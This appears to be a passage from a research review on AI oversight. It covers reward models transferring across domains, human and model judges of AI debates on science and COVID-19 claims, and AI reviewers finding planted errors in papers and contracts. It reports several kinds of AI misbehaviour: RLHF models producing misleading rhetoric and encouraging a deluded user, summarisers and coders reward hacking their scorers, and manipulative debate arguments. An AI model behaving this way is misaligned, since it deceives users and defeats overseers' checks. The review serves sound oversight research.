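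Both sides agree that training on approval can reward misleading behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the model encouraged a user who felt like both a god and a prophet. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. The two sides disagree about how large the effect is when the reward model has the information it needs.

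### From Reddit posts to news articles

A reward model may also fail on a kind of work it wasn't trained on. In an early test, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labelers' preferences about the news summaries 66.5% of the time, and the smaller one 62.4%. Two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model lost very little by changing domain. The summarizer trained on its scores also wrote good news summaries, though it hadn't been trained to summarize news.

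Moving from Reddit posts to news was a small change, because any labeler can read and compare summaries of both. Agreement with labelers also does not show that false statements were caught, since even careful readers of short stories often missed them.

The reward model also had to withstand a summariser that was trying to raise its score. Stiennon and colleagues limited this pressure with a penalty, so that the full reward for a summary y of a post x was

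R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the trained summariser gives to the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before reinforcement learning. A smaller β lets the summariser move further from its original behaviour. With light training, labelers liked the summaries more. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while labelers' actual preference fell, until the reward model gave high scores to summaries that people disliked. This happened on Reddit posts, the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A reward model whose scores match people's preferences on ordinary news summaries may therefore fail once training exploits its errors.

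### From code to history, and from textbooks to fiction

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tried 69 such changes of material. Each time, they trained a reward model on one set of instructions and tested whether it could pick the better of two responses in another. They divided its accuracy by the best accuracy they could get when training on the new material itself:

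elicitation = accuracy without practice on the new material / accuracy with practice on it

A LLaMA-30B reward model trained only on Python problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, an elicitation of 87%. This looks like strong evidence that skill at judging answers carries over from code to a very different subject.

But the wrong responses usually came from ChatGPT, which had been told to write poor answers that were hard to spot, so a judge might do well by noticing which response read more naturally. Clymer and colleagues therefore compared the trained reward models with a rule that needs no such training: choose the response to which the original language model assigns a higher probability. The reward models agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples, more often than they chose the right response (66%).

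Some trick instructions told the responder not to do something, but mentioned that it would receive $100 if it did. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave the disobedient response a higher score. Larger models generalised better between ordinary subjects, but on average they did no better on the trick instructions.

The researchers collected 15 of the hardest changes between training and test data into a benchmark. One goes from US history in a textbook to US history in fiction, and another from easy code to hard code. These subjects seem close, which suggests that apparent similarity is a poor guide to whether a reward model will transfer. On 6 of the 15 changes, even the best of seven training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse.

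For most changes, adding about six examples of the new material to a training set of 650 altered the results completely. This helps a developer only if they can get reliable verdicts on a few examples from the new domain.

### Judging stories by quality

Those experiments mostly used responses with something wrong in them. More recent tests measure whether reward models can tell a good story from a dull one when neither contains an obvious error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and collaborators, collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including fiction, poetry and scripts. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or bad grammar, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text.

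The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the annotators. The first four models output only a score, while the last three write out their reasoning first.

| Reward model | English fiction | All English | All Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | 33.9 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 33.9 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 53.1 | 52.0 |
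| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.9 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 57.4 | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 58.6 | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6 | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The four models without written reasoning averaged 52.7%, close to guessing. The first two have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error, so at least one of those rows is unreliable. The abstract gives 81.8% for models that reason first, but this is the best model's English score. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% across both languages.

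*Beyond Correctness* contrasts the 52.7% with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a benchmark where the worse response often contains a factual error or something unsafe. The two tests differ in task as well as subject, because the researchers deliberately removed such errors from the writing pairs. Comparing writing with mathematics has the same problem, since a sum has one correct answer but careful readers can disagree about a poem. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) tested Skywork-Gemma-2-27B on school mathematics and found an error rate above 12%, the highest of the reward models it compared. The same model did far worse on writing, where its choices were close to random.

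The low scores are therefore little evidence of whether a reward model could judge what Russell fears most. That question has an accepted answer, which a judge can look for in the text, whereas the quality of the story is a matter of taste. A reward model that judges quality poorly could still be good at questions like the one about Russell.

Training on people's choices between stories seems to help. *LitBench* (2025) found that reward models trained on such choices did better than general language models without that training. The pairwise judge in *UniCreative* (2026) agreed with human preferences 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best models that output only a score.

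The evidence is mixed on whether judges do better when they write out their reasoning first. In *LitBench*, step-by-step reasoning reduced a trained judge's accuracy to 72%, although it usually helps with mathematics and code. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best judge reasoned first, but another judge that did so was barely better than chance. The two benchmarks also measure different preferences, since *LitBench* uses votes from Reddit users and *Beyond Correctness* uses judgments from trained annotators.

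### Methods that start with checkable work

Early researchers tested oversight on stories partly because ordinary readers could judge them, and hoped the methods would extend to technical work. Many training methods are now developed on technical work first and then extended to tasks like writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) attributes much recent progress to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, where a program can check the answer. It tries to make training equally reliable for expert writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also concerns training in domains where no program can check the answer.

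Checkable tasks are attractive because the developer doesn't have to show the model how to do them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model can try its own approach, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. The guide contrasts checking by a program with checking by a neural network "that can be fooled". But the code reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment was also a program, and the model learned to pass its two tests without solving more problems.

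The training procedure carries over to writing, but the check does not. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) notes that creative writing has no ground-truth answer and that even human judges often disagree about it, so developers need a different reward. The model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) was trained with rule-based checkers for code and logic, and with a separate reward model for tasks without checkable answers, which compares each response with a fixed reference. That reward model is again a learned judge, with the weaknesses that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020. Debate during training reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems and might help here too, but those problems had an answer key to confirm that it worked.

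Simple programs can check some features of writing. When *Aligning Autoresearch* trained a model on a learned reward for expert writing, the model's sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons drifted from those of human writers. Adding programs that measured these features brought them back towards normal without lowering the learned reward. This fixes distortions that a developer has already noticed and can count. Invented evidence, like the statistics about open-access publishing, would pass all of these checks.

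None of these studies trains a judge to find errors in code and then measures how many false answers about a story it accepts, or does the reverse. QuALITY's answer key and the programming tests would make both experiments possible.

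## Non-experts judging debates about science

Judges of the story debates had no prior opinion about Russell, but many people already have opinions, possibly wrong ones, about whether masks stop a virus or whether a working quantum computer exists. Experiments with science debates therefore need to record what each judge believed beforehand.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote claims about ten scientific and technological topics, including quantum computers, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. Each topic had a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of narrower claims to match. For supersonic aircraft, the true general statement was that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, and the false one was that nobody has managed it reliably. In one of the narrower pairs, about US policy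 in the 1970s, the true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which restricted an existing market. The false claim was that it paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable.

Each judge first chose one of the general statements, which showed whether her initial belief was true or false. She then chose between the narrower claims, read three rounds of debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters knew far more about the subject than she did, a gap similar to the one in the story experiments. But the debaters had no text to quote from, so she had no verified quotations to rely on.

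### How people's answers changed

The five human experiments produced 507 judgments. The table covers the three in which people judged alone. In the last one, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a different question on the same topic.

| Protocol | Starting belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
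| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Assigned consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Assigned consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Assigned consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, related question | True | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Debate, related question | False | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% |
| Debate, related question | All | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong claim to the right one and 4 switched the other way (p = .028). After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right claim and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

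The improvement with debate is modest, but it is evidence that people can use an argument they cannot check. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its improvement may reflect an unluckily low start, and the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. People who began with a false belief improved most, but they were still wrong more often than right.

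The related questions tested whether a debate had corrected the underlying belief. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because this score almost equals the 57.6% on the claims that people had read about. But the margin of error on the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment does not settle whether the benefit carries over.

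### Groups of judges

To test whether several judges could correct each other's mistakes, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%.

Most of that gain came from the debate itself, since single judges in an overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right with probability

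3p² − 2p³

which is about 66% when p is 0.61. Judges who have read the same debate probably share some mistakes, so a simple vote can be expected to fall short of that.

Discussion helped even less. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by five points. When each person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

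Panels of AI judges tended to conform. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different assigned personalities, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personalities mattered.

### Model judges on the same debates

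The researchers gave the same debates to eight models, with these results.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
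| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

The weaker models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chance of being confused by it. This weakens the suggestion in the paper's title that people are better than weaker models at learning from debate. Even Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell six points, was still right far more often than the human judges.

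The small models' accuracy also depended on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude showed no such effect in a similar test.

The team had models imitate people with false beliefs by writing those beliefs into the models' instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

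### Claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people feel strongly about. It used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages, including misinformation sites, but the judge couldn't open the pages.

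The team recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. They judged 448 debates and 448 assigned consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

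Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with a 15.2-point advantage over consultancy. Compared with their own first answers, mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. The advantage over consultancy is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy did them more harm. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics, perhaps because sceptics were warier of an official-sounding adviser. The overall difference between the groups could be due to chance.

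The comparison between protocols is not entirely fair either, because the team ran the consultancies first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started only about two points higher, so they weren't much better informed, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

The two studies also tested different kinds of prior belief. The sceptics' general outlook hardly affected their first answers, which were nearly as accurate as those of mainstream judges. The study by Carro and colleagues was a harder test of whether debate can change the minds of people who are mistaken, because the false belief pointed directly to the false claim. Only 20% to 38% of the people who held that belief started with the right answer, depending on the experiment.

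### When the AI is usually right

Both studies compared debate with a consultant that was wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving human judges help could work better than open consultancy, in which the AI gives its own best answer.

Their questions had two options and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and the invented language Lojban. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to check that GPT-4 had written. For a question asking for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", the two options differed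 by one word, and the list included looking up both words.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People who saw its answer and did their own research were right on 74%, and those who also had the list of suggestions were right on 73%. The list may not have helped because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer about contract law may contain several true statements, and someone who confirms those may trust the conclusion as well.

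Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but this is the pattern we would expect if seeing GPT-4's answers moved everyone's scores closer to GPT-4's own accuracy.

An earlier experiment with 192 people was slightly more encouraging. Each person discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of them correctly when asked directly. Half the people first read arguments for both options, much like a debate with one turn per side. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the study found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

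### Why the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose a share a of the AI's answers are right. The judge rejects a share x of the right answers and a share y of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is

a(1 − x) + (1 − a)y

If she always agreed with the AI, her accuracy would be a. She therefore beats simple agreement only if

(1 − a)y > ax

In assigned consultancy, the AI argues for the right answer half the time (a = 1/2), so the judge only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she must reject wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times as often. The same judge can therefore look helpful against one baseline and harmful against the other.

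Debate on the ten science topics would do badly against the stricter baseline of asking GPT-5.2 directly. People were right 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, but would have been right about 85% of the time if they had asked the model.

Debate can still be useful, because always agreeing with the AI gives it nothing to learn from in training and is a poor policy if the AI may be trying to mislead. But a developer who wants more accurate answers today needs to know whether a protocol beats simply trusting the AI. When Recchia and colleagues published, they knew of no public test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

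They also reanalysed the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Some of the success may have come from people answering what they knew and trusting the assistant on the rest. If so, the advantage should shrink as models learn what people used to know better. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would also link longer conversations to wrong answers. Nor does trusting the assistant on unfamiliar questions explain the improvement on QuALITY.

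### Models in place of people

Much of the evidence comparing oversight across domains comes from model judges. The 2024 nine-task comparison, the later debates on code and logic, and the disagreement-resolution study by Jiang and colleagues all used them, partly because they cost less than human judges. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people.

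These results apply directly where a model will do the judging, as in DeepMind's debate training. They are weaker evidence about people, even when the two kinds of judge are equally accurate. On the COVID-19 claims, people were right after 70.1% of debates and GPT-4o after 69.8%, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of them. Two judges with those scores whose mistakes were unrelated would agree about 58% of the time:

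0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 ≈ 0.58

GPT-4o was therefore a good guide to people's average accuracy but not to which claims would mislead them. Giving it each human judge's age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs didn't solve this. Agreement fell to 66.1%, while accuracy rose to as much as 78.5%. That was well above the accuracy of the people it was supposed to imitate, which is a problem because a stand-in for human overseers should make the same mistakes they do.

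Models can match people more closely when rating debate speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, although strong models tended to give lower scores. But rating how well someone argues is different from deciding who is right.

Model judges can also help researchers choose what to test on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested manipulative arguments on six models and kept those that swayed at least one model and pushed none the other way. These arguments also swayed people. The team didn't show people the arguments that had failed on models, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the models predicted human reactions.

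Debates about hidden stories helped human judges and GPT-4 Turbo about equally, since neither had seen the story. In debates about established science, a model judge's training data usually covers the subject, which non-experts usually haven't read about. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by using findings published after the model's training ended, which would be new to both judges.

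## Finding errors in scientific papers and contracts

Judges in the science debates chose between two short claims. Someone reviewing a scientific paper or a contract has to search a long document for mistakes without knowing how many there are, if any.

Researchers measure how well a reviewer finds errors by planting some, much as OpenAI did in summaries and code. They alter a few passages of a real document and calculate the reviewer's recall, which is the share of the changes the reviewer reports. This gives them an answer key for a document that had none, but it covers only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

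*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and that training them helped little.

### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak made them subtler, deleting text as well as altering it. For example, Litvak deleted a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

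The best of the eleven systems, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's details of preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, because without these details a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

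A missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong number, which usually conflicts with something else in the paper. To spot the omission, a reviewer must know what that kind of paper should contain. She must also decide whether it matters. Many sound studies were never preregistered, for example, so a paper that doesn't mention preregistration isn't necessarily flawed.

Pooling helped a good deal, but less than it would have if the systems had made unrelated mistakes. In that case, the expected number of errors missed by all eleven would be 100 times the product of their miss rates:

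100 × 0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × … × 0.70 ≈ 0.02

The actual number was seven. The systems tended to miss the same errors because some systems were versions of the same model and some errors were harder than others.

Litvak did not count false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments that didn't match a known error were right. Systems that commented more tended to catch more errors, so part of a high score may just come from making more comments.

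### False alarms and errors in citations

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also had the AI reviewers assess unaltered copies. For most systems, less than 10% of complaints about the unaltered papers were clearly false. The leading systems' complaints about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The study used models and automatic checks to judge the complaints, and did not count those rated ambiguous as false.

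The team also built a reviewer, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers, uses algebra software to check equations, and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the claims made about them. The table compares the share of planted errors Skepthical found with the share found by GPT-5.5, the best single model, when given detailed instructions.

| Type of error | Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | Astrophysics: Skepthical | Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | Machine learning: Skepthical |
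|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.2% | 46.7% | 57.8% | 53.3% |
| Numbers | 79.5% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 73.8% | 91.1% | 77.8% |
| General | 72.7% | 82.2% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| All | 61.3% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.7% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find because the evidence is usually in another document. In machine learning, the models seemed to spot many of these errors from memory of the cited work. In astrophysics they did not, and fetching the cited papers made a large difference. A reviewer based on the coding agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers, but it never did so when reviewing the astrophysics papers.

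Zubeldia and colleagues excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments because these rarely have a clear right answer. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well systems find the kind of omission that every system in Litvak's test missed.

Results were similar across a wider range of subjects. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system caught 71.6% of them, and pooling six models raised this to 83.3%. They also put the system online for anyone to use, and its comments received 1.44 favourable votes for every unfavourable one. Most complaints concerned false alarms and trivial objections.

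### Mistakes that authors admitted

Real mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones, since they have already got past the authors and often reviewers too. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 papers, each of which led to a correction or retraction. The researchers included only errors that the paper's own authors had acknowledged and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. Most are faulty equations and proofs (37), duplicated images (27) or inconsistent data (18). Only two concern the set-up of an experiment, a category that includes missing controls.

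The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the listed errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a listed error. A person using it would have read about sixteen reported problems for each listed error it found.

Newer systems do much better on at least part of SPOT. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested their tool on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and gives each to a reviewing agent that also has the whole paper. Another agent merges the reports and checks them with a web search. The tool found 26 of the 29 errors (89.7%), while a single call to the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one paper, the single call accepted a false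 claim about a kind of mathematical space, but the full tool constructed a counterexample.

Google's researchers list these scores beside SPOT's original 21.1%, but warn that the grading differs. The older figure also includes duplicated images, of which o3 found none. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% when given four attempts. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards so that the models of the time were unlikely to have seen them in training, but this is probably no longer true of newer models. The gap between the tool and the single call is better evidence of progress, because both used the same model and grader.

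This test did not report false alarms either. In surveys of authors who had used the tool before submitting to two computer science conferences, more than 90% called it mostly or very helpful. But only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models plant serious errors in machine-learning papers, altering each so that a key claim no longer held. This produced 713 test cases. The best model, GPT-5, included the faulty passage among its three most likely candidates 19.2% of the time. The passage was among its ten most likely candidates 39.1% of the time, so a person who checked all ten would still have missed most of the errors.

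These tests treat the original papers as largely sound, which may be too generous. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of them. The researchers examined 316 of its reports and confirmed 263 (83.2%), most of them minor. The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that they had planted in other papers. If both rates held across the whole collection, the average number of real mistakes per paper would be roughly

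4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This estimate is rough because the confirmed reports came from papers with at least one potentially serious problem. It still casts doubt on SPOT's false-alarm figure, which counts every complaint outside SPOT's list of errors as false. Son and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that models were finding real errors the list had missed. But if published papers contain several mistakes each, some of those complaints were probably right.

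### Reviewers with and without AI

In most of these tests the AI worked alone, but for oversight it matters more whether a person finds more errors with its help. No published trial appears to have measured this with planted errors in scientific papers. The AI conference AAAI ran a large trial of AI reviews on the papers submitted to its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports from 5,834 survey responses that people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy, though readers can prefer a review that missed the main mistake. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a comparison of human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams, but their task was to replicate results, not to find errors in a manuscript.

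There is better evidence from law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studies cases in which a company sues over a debt and the defendant never responds. A court must still check the company's documents, about 55 pages per case. The team randomly assigned 66 law students to review such files with or without an AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation and quoted the relevant passages, which software had matched to the file.

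Students with the assistant were 26% faster than students without it. Averaged over the seven requirements, they were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for students without it. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time, about one point less than students using it, and that difference was not statistically significant. The AI alone is a stricter baseline than unaided people, and people who checked GPT-4's answers to law and medicine questions also failed to beat it. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students had avoided.

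Much of the improvement came from assisted students wrongly rejecting fewer files. Of the eleven files with a defect serious enough to block the judgment, unaided students rejected eight and assisted students rejected nine.

The assistant worked from a fixed list of requirements, including evidence that each file must contain. A reviewer can use such a list to check for omissions by answering specific questions, such as whether the file includes a signed declaration. The trial was a weak test of this approach, though, because every file had the required declaration and proof that the defendant had agreed to the debt. Six files lacked proper documentation of who had owned the debt, and students noticed half of these problems whether or not they used the assistant. A list also covers only the omissions that its author anticipated.

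### Planted discrepancies in contracts

There is less evidence on contracts than on debt files. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to alter agreements from two existing collections, producing more than 7,500 flawed contracts. The flaws include vague wording, inconsistent terms, broken cross-references and omissions. Some flaws contradict another part of the contract, and others contradict the law.

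The researchers tested four models, all now old, on whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed contracts, but it also flagged so many sound ones that its overall accuracy on the larger collection was about 48%. When asked which law a flaw violated, every model was right less than 14% of the time. Omissions were especially hard for two of the models on one collection, but no type of flaw was hardest for all four. The answer key also has weaknesses, because three language-technology researchers checked only a quarter of the planted flaws, and the one legal expert involved assessed only whether the categories were realistic.

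More recent models also miss many relevant points. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tested Japanese contract review by giving models a client's situation and one clause, then asking them to identify risks and suggest changes. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.8% of the points in the official commentary, which a committee working with lawyers had written. The project's own specialised model covered about half as many.

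False alarms are also a problem in other legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a test on legal briefs with errors planted in their citations. The system with the highest recall found 83% of the errors, but flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. The systems reliably caught citations of nonexistent cases, but not misrepresentations of real ones.

None of these studies compares lawyers reviewing contracts with and without AI. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) tests whether models outperform junior lawyers at finding problems in contracts, but not whether a model's help improves the lawyers' work. In the closest trial, which Worledge and colleagues mention, four lawyers checked dataset licences with an AI tool. The trial found large time savings but did not measure accuracy.

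Nobody appears to have tested an oversight protocol on contract review. Researchers have used multiple-choice questions about contract law, but none seem to have asked a judge to use debate, consultancy or written critiques to decide whether an actual contract is sound.

### Why quoting the clause is not enough

Debate worked on stories largely because debaters could quote the passage that mattered. Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier may pass on its data, and an AI adviser quotes this invented clause:

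> 4.1 The Supplier shall not share Customer Data with any third party.

The quotation is genuine, but a definition 30 pages later limits "Customer Data" to data that the customer has marked confidential in writing. If the customer has never marked anything, the supplier can share all of the customer's data. A quotation checker would still approve the adviser's answer, because the clause appears in the contract exactly as quoted.

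Debate might work better here than a single adviser, because an opponent could quote the definition. But the definition may depend on a schedule or a later amendment, which the opponent would also have to find. In the debates about stories, judges often went wrong because the honest debater had missed the best quotation.

Now suppose the contract never requires the supplier to delete the data when the agreement ends. No passage shows this, but a debate could still provide indirect evidence. If one debater claims the term is missing, the other could refute the claim by quoting it. When a capable opponent who wants to win can't find the term, the judge has some reason to believe it is missing.

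She would still have to know whether its absence matters, which depends on what the law provides when a contract doesn't address an issue. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite an American case, *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, in which the contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages (indirect losses from a breach). The omission led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee.

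### When many papers share a mistake

A body of research is harder to judge than a single paper or contract, because a reviewer must also decide what the results show together. In the earlier example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers each offer evidence that a new AI system has no hidden goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds start even and each paper alone would double the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become

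2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

or 99.9%. If all ten rest on the same uncertain assumption, so that the other nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would find no error in any of them.

Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AI agents do the research. Copies of one model share training data and habits, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They can also produce far more papers than people can read, and human reviewers may not think to look for some of their mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested.

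Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, a standard formula for the value of n votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If nine judges are worth only two independent votes, their correlation ρ must be about 0.44, and even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. Adding judges of a different kind would help more, and people may provide some of that variety. In a study with 45 scientists, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers.

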